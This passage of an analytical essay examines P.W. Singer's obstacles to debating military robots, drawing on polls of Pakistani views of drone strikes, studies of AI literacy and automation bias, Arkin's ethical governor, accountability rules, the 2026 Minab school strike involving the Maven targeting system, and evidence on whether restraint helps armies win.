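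South Korea did have a public controversy over autonomous weapons in 2018, although foreigners started it. KAIST, the country's leading research university, had opened a center for defense and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), researchers from 30 countries said they would not visit or work with KAIST until its president promised that it would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. One of them was Benjamin Kuipers, who had described to Singer how military money changes a career. According to The Korea Times (2018), the center's four main tasks were a command system, navigation for unmanned submarines, pilot training and object tracking. The president denied that KAIST intended to build "killer robots", and the signatories, by then 56, called off the boycott within days, according to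 Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018).

No South Korean signed the letter, which is unsurprising because it asked scholars abroad to cut their ties with a Korean university. One signatory worked in Japan, and others worked in Hong Kong, Taiwan and mainland China. The episode is little evidence of what ordinary South Koreans thought, but it does show that the head of a Korean university found the accusation damaging enough to answer at once.

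### The elder and the cookie

Singer's obstacle of magic comes from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who held that people cannot tell a sufficiently advanced technology from magic. Singer adds that people fear such technology for that reason. His first example is from 1891, when warriors of the Hehe people, in what is now Tanzania, surrounded a lone German colonist, who killed almost 1,000 of them with a machine gun. Singer calls the gun "a box that spat out bullets", but he gives no evidence of what the warriors believed about it. A person armed with a spear has reason to fear a machine gun even if they know exactly how it works.

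Singer's modern example is a meeting in Pakistan's tribal areas, where the United States had carried out more than 150 drone strikes. An elder enjoyed the sweet bread his hosts served, and said the Americans must have "the power of the devil behind them" because they killed their enemies from so far away. An American special operations official told Singer the story in March 2009, with a chuckle. "You have a guy who's never eaten a cookie before," the official said, adding that such a man would naturally see a drone as black magic.

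Singer concludes that the elder thought the Americans evil because he did not understand the technology, and "not because of civilian casualties or the like". Nothing in the story supports this explanation. Singer never spoke to the elder and doesn't report anyone asking him about civilians. People who understand a weapon also call its users devils. The Lebanese editor thought drones cowardly, and he presumably knew how they worked.

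A poll from the same region suggests the opposite. In June and July 2010, two American organizations, the New America Foundation and Terror Free Tomorrow, surveyed residents for *Public Opinion in Pakistan's Tribal Regions* (2010). More than three-quarters opposed the drone strikes. According to Drone Wars UK's *British citizen killed by drone strike as Pakistan opposition to drones increases* (2010), 48 percent thought the strikes mostly killed civilians, 33 percent thought they killed both civilians and militants, and only 16 percent thought they hit militants accurately. In an earlier survey by a group in Islamabad, 80 percent had considered the strikes accurate. Neither result is very reliable, because people in a war zone may be afraid to tell a stranger what they think.

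Pew's national polls are more consistent. Pew Research Center's *Little Knowledge of Drone Strikes in Pakistan* reported that in 2010 only 35 percent of Pakistanis had heard of the strikes. Of this group, 93 percent thought them a bad thing, and about half believed that the United States was acting without their government's approval. By 2012, 55 percent had heard of the strikes, according to Pew's *Little Support in Pakistan for American Drone Strikes Targeting Extremist Leaders*. Of these, 97 percent thought them bad and 94 percent said that they killed too many innocent people. The polls do not prove why any individual objected, and they did not offer the devil as an explanation. Still, Pakistanis had reasons for anger, about deaths and sovereignty, that require no belief in magic.

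*What Pakistanis Think About U.S. Drone Strikes and Why* (Fair, Kaltenthaler and Miller, 2014) gives Singer some support. It analyzed the 2010 data and found that Pakistanis with less education were more likely to oppose the strikes. The effect was small, about four percentage points between the least and the most educated, compared with almost 16 points between women and men. Fair and colleagues explain it by what people read, since educated Pakistanis were more likely to come across arguments in favor of drones. *A Problematic Study of Drone Strikes in Pakistan* (2014), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the poll's questions "seriously flawed". The questions describe the strikes as aimed at leaders of extremist groups, which many opponents doubted.

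### Ignorance and trust

Singer sees the same suspicion of advanced technology in the United States. He cites the fear of vaccines, the debate over climate change, and the 18 percent of Americans who believe that the Sun revolves around the Earth. But these examples differ from the elder's supposed fear. Singer quotes the journalist Michael Specter, who wrote that "when people don't like facts, they ignore them", and people must understand a fact at least roughly before they can dislike it. Singer also lists the "useless trust" that Americans place in dietary supplements, where people want more of a product they don't understand.

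Experiments on AI have found the same thing. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) combined data from several countries with six further studies and found that people who know less about AI are usually more willing to use it. They were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did things that seem to require a human being. Thinking AI more capable or more ethical did not explain their willingness. The pattern was weaker for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. Singer and Clarke may therefore be right that people take advanced technology for magic, but Singer assumes that magic frightens people, and in these studies it attracted them.

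Tully and colleagues studied consumers, while Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a task closer to war. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some of them advice from an AI system and others advice from a human analyst. They were looking for automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among those who knew the most.

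This supports only part of Singer's claim. Complete novices do seem a bit wary, as he would expect of the elder, but a little knowledge can produce too much trust. Such trust hinders debate as much as fear does, and perhaps more, because a frightened person at least raises an objection, even if confused, while someone in awe of a targeting system sees nothing to discuss. It also complicates Singer's hope that the public will come to accept the science behind new weapons. A short course might make wary people overconfident, and a longer one might leave them less enthusiastic about the technology than they were at the start.

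It is hard to say how far these results apply to the people who buy and use weapons. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were members of the public with nobody's life at stake, whereas soldiers are trained, answer to superiors and have very little time to decide. Training might reduce automation bias, and time pressure might increase it.

Polls of civilians are an even poorer guide to governments. In 2018, three-quarters of South Koreans opposed autonomous weapons, but according to Amnesty International USA, their government would not support negotiations on a treaty against them. To learn how officials discuss such weapons, researchers would have to interview them or read their records. Singer interviewed one official, who told him the cookie story. The story is weak evidence about the elder but direct evidence about the official, who attributed Pakistani hostility to ignorance and so had no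 need to ask whether the strikes were wrong.

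## Law, distance and the value of restraint: the record of war

Singer's other three obstacles concern war itself: the mess of real battle, the distance between a decision and its effect, and the suspicion of ethics. The evidence comes from research on past wars and from attacks, the most important of which happened at a primary school in Iran sixteen years after he wrote.

### A conscience in software

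People have often hoped that better weapons would make war less cruel. Singer (2009) recalled in *Military Robots and the Laws of War* that John Donne predicted in 1621 that cannons would do this, and that Richard Gatling expected the same of his rapid-fire gun. In a more recent version of this hope, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an ethical governor, software that would stop a weapon from firing when the laws of war forbid it.

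Arkin, Ulam and Duncan described the design in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). The governor sits between the program that chooses a robot's actions and the weapon. It contains prohibitions from the laws of war and obligations from the orders for a mission. The weapon may fire only if an obligation requires it and no prohibition applies.

Singer called the governor "vaporware", a product that existed only as a design. This was a little harsh, since Arkin's team had run a prototype in simulation. However, a simulated drone can be given information that a real one would have to determine on its own.

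Singer's better objections would apply even to a finished robot. One is that enemies adapt to rules. An American Ranger in Somalia recalled a gunman who fired from between two kneeling women while four children sat on his back. Programmers would have to choose between forbidding the robot to shoot near civilians, which would protect the gunman, and allowing it, which might kill the children.

In such cases, the laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but no treaty sets the number of civilian deaths that would be excessive. In his 2009 essay, Singer imagined a robot working through a checklist: is the target a Soviet-made T-80 tank, is it in a free-fire zone, and are there civilians within 200 meters? The checklist works for a tank in a desert, but it is little help with a man who is plotting an attack he hasn't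 yet carried out.

Arkin defended his project in the same issue of the journal, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that a robot need not be perfect, only better than human soldiers, and that this was a low standard. In a 2006 Army survey of American troops in Iraq, about 10 percent admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. A robot does not need to shoot first to save itself, and it feels no anger. Arkin also hoped it would avoid people's habit of fitting new information to what they already expect, which he thought had contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

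This answers part of Singer's case. The Somali gunman would defeat many human soldiers too, so the example shows only that software can't be perfect, which Arkin had conceded. But Arkin was comparing data on human soldiers with hopes for robots. He also compared robots with frightened soldiers on the spot, when armies can instead use a person steering an unmanned system, who has its sensors and is also out of danger.

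Robert Sparrow surveyed the dispute in *Robots and Respect* (2016) and granted that the case for autonomous weapons was stronger than critics had usually admitted, at least in restricted settings. He based his own opposition on respect, arguing that even in war people owe their enemies a relationship in which one person decides to kill another, and that a machine cannot take part in it. Better software can't answer that objection, but upholding it would do little for a civilian whom a more accurate machine would have spared. The debate had thus moved some way from Singer's question of whether the governor could work, toward the question of whether using it would be wrong even if it did.

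### Who answers for the bomb

Singer explains the obstacle of distance by comparing aircraft. The B-24 bomber carried more bombs farther than the B-17, and the Reaper drone improved on the Predator in the same way. But the Reaper is also smarter, with software that can pick out footprints in a field and trace them back to where they began. Singer argues that human intent still lies behind such a machine, but a decision made thousands of miles away or years earlier may determine what it does now. Military law, by contrast, focuses on individual intent and the commander on the scene.

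His 2009 example is an American F-16 pilot who saw flashes on the ground in Afghanistan in 2002 and thought insurgents were firing at him. He dropped a 500-pound bomb without the required permission. The flashes came from Canadian troops on a training exercise, and the bomb killed four of them and wounded eight. A hearing found the pilot guilty of dereliction of duty. A Navy officer asked who would have been accountable if the aircraft had been autonomous: the programmers who wrote the faulty software, the squadron's commanding officer, the commander who authorized the aircraft's use, or all of them.

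Singer thought traditional accountability was secure as long as a person remained "in the loop". The pilot's case gives reason to doubt this. The Air Force first charged him with manslaughter, but he ultimately received a reprimand and a fine of less than $6,000.

For autonomous robots, Singer proposed three rules:

- They should use only non-lethal weapons on their own, and a person must authorize lethal force.
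- Their right to self-defense should be limited. The Pentagon had already argued that a drone could fire first at a radar that was tracking it.
- Their makers and commanders should answer for what they do. A programmer whose mistake destroys a village should face criminal prosecution, and a commander should be responsible for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen.

The last rule would require records tracing responsibility from the designer to the commander in the field. Singer still held to it fifteen years later. New America's *Peter Singer* (2024) introduces an interview with him, headlined with the claim that humans must be held responsible for the decisions of AI weapons. In the interview he also raised the question of "machine permissibility", his term for what a machine should be allowed to do and what should be left to people.

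### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. US forces were choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the system helped to identify top-priority targets and select weapons. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

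Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. An Iranian prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them students. The building had once belonged to a neighboring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard but had been separate from it for more than a decade, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). When the missiles hit, teachers had begun phoning parents to come and collect their children.

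The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. In May the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. In June President Trump said that "mistakes are made", but also that he didn't think it was the United States. The Pentagon began an investigation in March and had not published its findings by late November.

The closest thing to an official finding comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which in September found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had struck the school and committed the war crime of an indiscriminate attack (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission rejected the explanation that missiles meant for the base had gone astray. It concluded that US forces had aimed at the building without doing everything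 feasible to verify that it was a military target, a failure it called "beyond mere negligence" (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). Because the mission based the crime on recklessness, it did not have to find that anyone knew children were inside. Reasonable grounds are a lower standard than a criminal court would need, and American officials never answered the mission's requests for information.

Explanations of how the mistake happened rest mostly on anonymous officials. One told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that this had not reached the people who developed targets. The most detailed account is *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of American press reports by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The analyst's note was in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, although commercial satellite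 images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a soccer field. Some staff at the regional command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

Maven's part in the decision is even less certain. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. Only the unpublished investigation could confirm either claim.

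If the officials are right, the case closely fits Singer's description of distance, because a clerical failure in 2019 contributed to the deaths of children in 2026 and no commander on the scene could see the building's walls. But advanced technology did not create this problem. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence officers had mistaken it for another building and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Maven may have made such errors more dangerous by speeding up the process. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review a target.

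Minab also shows a weakness in Singer's first rule. If Petraeus is right, a person authorized the lethal force and the children still died. A person is a poor safeguard when they have very little time, the label in the database is wrong, and they perhaps trust the machine too much. Singer's later question about permissibility is more useful here, because it can cover what a machine may recommend as well as when it may fire.

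An ethical governor might not have saved the school either. If the database listed the building as part of a military base, no prohibition would have applied. Software that compared the listing with recent satellite images could have caught the error, but Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI tools lack such safeguards because militaries seldom request them.

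Singer's rule on accountability holds up best, since the UN mission's charge of recklessness is close to his test of what a reasonable person could have foreseen. It is unclear whether anyone will apply the rule. An American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which also had a person in the loop, killed ten civilians. The Defense Department accepted responsibility in less than a month but punished nobody.

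### "Why should we even bother?"

In the spring of 2010, Singer discussed military robots with two military lawyers at Old Dominion University. An audience member asked how they would explain to a mother whose son had been killed by terrorists in Iraq why anyone should care about ethics or the laws of war, and added, "Why should we even bother?"

Singer gives two answers. The first is that the son was a serviceman who swore an oath to the Constitution and the law, and this service to something beyond himself distinguished him from the people who killed him. The second is that respecting the laws of war is in an army's own interest, because armies that do so tend to win.

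Singer expected to have to make this case inside the military as well as outside it. Steven Metz of the Army War College had told him that many people considered international law a form of "asymmetric warfare", a way for weaker opponents to tie America down. By 2025 the Pentagon's leadership held a similar suspicion. That February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he didn't want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks". In September he told generals and admirals that the United States would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement", the orders that limit when troops may use force.

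Hegseth also cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office created at Congress's direction in 2022. Wes Bryant, who had led a branch of it, told the Associated Press that the cuts ended its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that US forces must not strike. A former Pentagon official called the Minab bombing a natural result of such changes, but they don't fully explain it. Bryant said people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date when he worked there, and the analyst's discovery had been lost years before Hegseth took office. The cuts may still have removed a chance to catch the error.

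Top officials' hostility to legal restraints did not end the debate, though. In July 2026, members of Congress publicly demanded the Pentagon's findings on the strike on a school in Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Mike Rounds, a senator from the president's own party, was among those pressing for a full report.

### Professionals and barbarians

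Singer's argument from self-interest rests on the sweeping claim that, in more than 5,000 years of war, "professionals almost always triumph over barbarians". He does not list the wars or count who won them.

The Mongols and the Romans are obvious counterexamples. The Mongols massacred the populations of whole cities and built the largest land empire in history. The Romans, who had some of the most disciplined soldiers of the ancient world, destroyed Carthage in 146 BC and sold the survivors into slavery. Singer treats professional skill and moral restraint as the same thing, but Rome's highly skilled soldiers won without much restraint.

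Even a careful count of wars could mislead. Alexander Downes argued in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006) that states often turn to killing civilians when they are desperate to win a long and costly war. If so, some brutal armies were already losing when they turned to brutality, and it may not have caused their defeat. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing similar places within a single war.

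The evidence from Vietnam supports Singer. In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011), Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas compared hamlets bombed by American and allied aircraft with similar hamlets that were not bombed, and found that bombing shifted control toward the Viet Cong. Dell and Querubin found a better comparison in *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention* (2018). The US military used a computer to turn the answers to 169 questions into a security score for each hamlet, then rounded the score. Hamlets just below a rounding threshold were much like those just above it but received more air strikes. Going from no strikes to the average number raised by 27 percentage points the chance that a hamlet had a Viet Cong squad.

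Evidence from Chechnya is hard to reconcile with the idea that cruelty always backfires. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), Jason Lyall studied Russian artillery fire there between 2000 and 2005. Because much of the shelling was close to random, he could match shelled villages with similar ones that escaped. Insurgent attacks fell by 24 percent in the shelled villages relative to the others. However, Lyall measured attacks, which is different from measuring success in winning the war or governing afterward.

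Downes concluded in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* (2007), a study centered on the Boer War, that indiscriminate violence can defeat guerrillas when the population is small, the territory is limited and the fighters have no refuge abroad. The British won that war after burning farms and putting Boer civilians in concentration camps, where more than 20,000 of them died, mostly children.

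Singer's example is Anbar province in Iraq, where he says tribes turned against al-Qaeda because its fighters were "wanton with violence" and American troops were not. Condra and Shapiro's *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012) partly supports him. Using records of violence in Iraq from 2004 to 2009, they found that insurgent attacks rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians. But attacks did not fall in this way in Sunni areas, and Anbar is overwhelmingly Sunni. The tribes may still have rebelled for the reason Singer gives, since a political break that took years to develop may not show up in weekly data on attacks.

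Restraint therefore helps in some wars, and probably helps most in those where civilians can choose which side to inform on. This is a weaker claim than Singer's, and it makes his appeal to self-interest risky. A commander who obeys the law only because it helps him win has no reason to obey it when he believes shelling a village will work. Singer's answer about service doesn't have this problem, because a soldier's oath doesn't depend on the law being useful.

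### Thirteen years in Geneva

Singer saw little chance that governments would soon update the Geneva Conventions. He exaggerated how old the rules were, since states had added two protocols in 1977. The first, which the United States never ratified, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and states to review new weapons. States have occasionally agreed to ban a weapon before any army used it regularly, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995.

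Autonomous weapons have been much harder to regulate. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for them, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, Russia also resisted binding rules, and the conference did not decide whether the result would be binding. Singer's prediction has held for sixteen years and will probably hold for several more.

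New rules might not cover a case like Minab. If a person approved the target, Maven was an advisory tool and not an autonomous weapon. The UN mission accused the United States of breaching a decades-old duty to check what a building is before bombing it.
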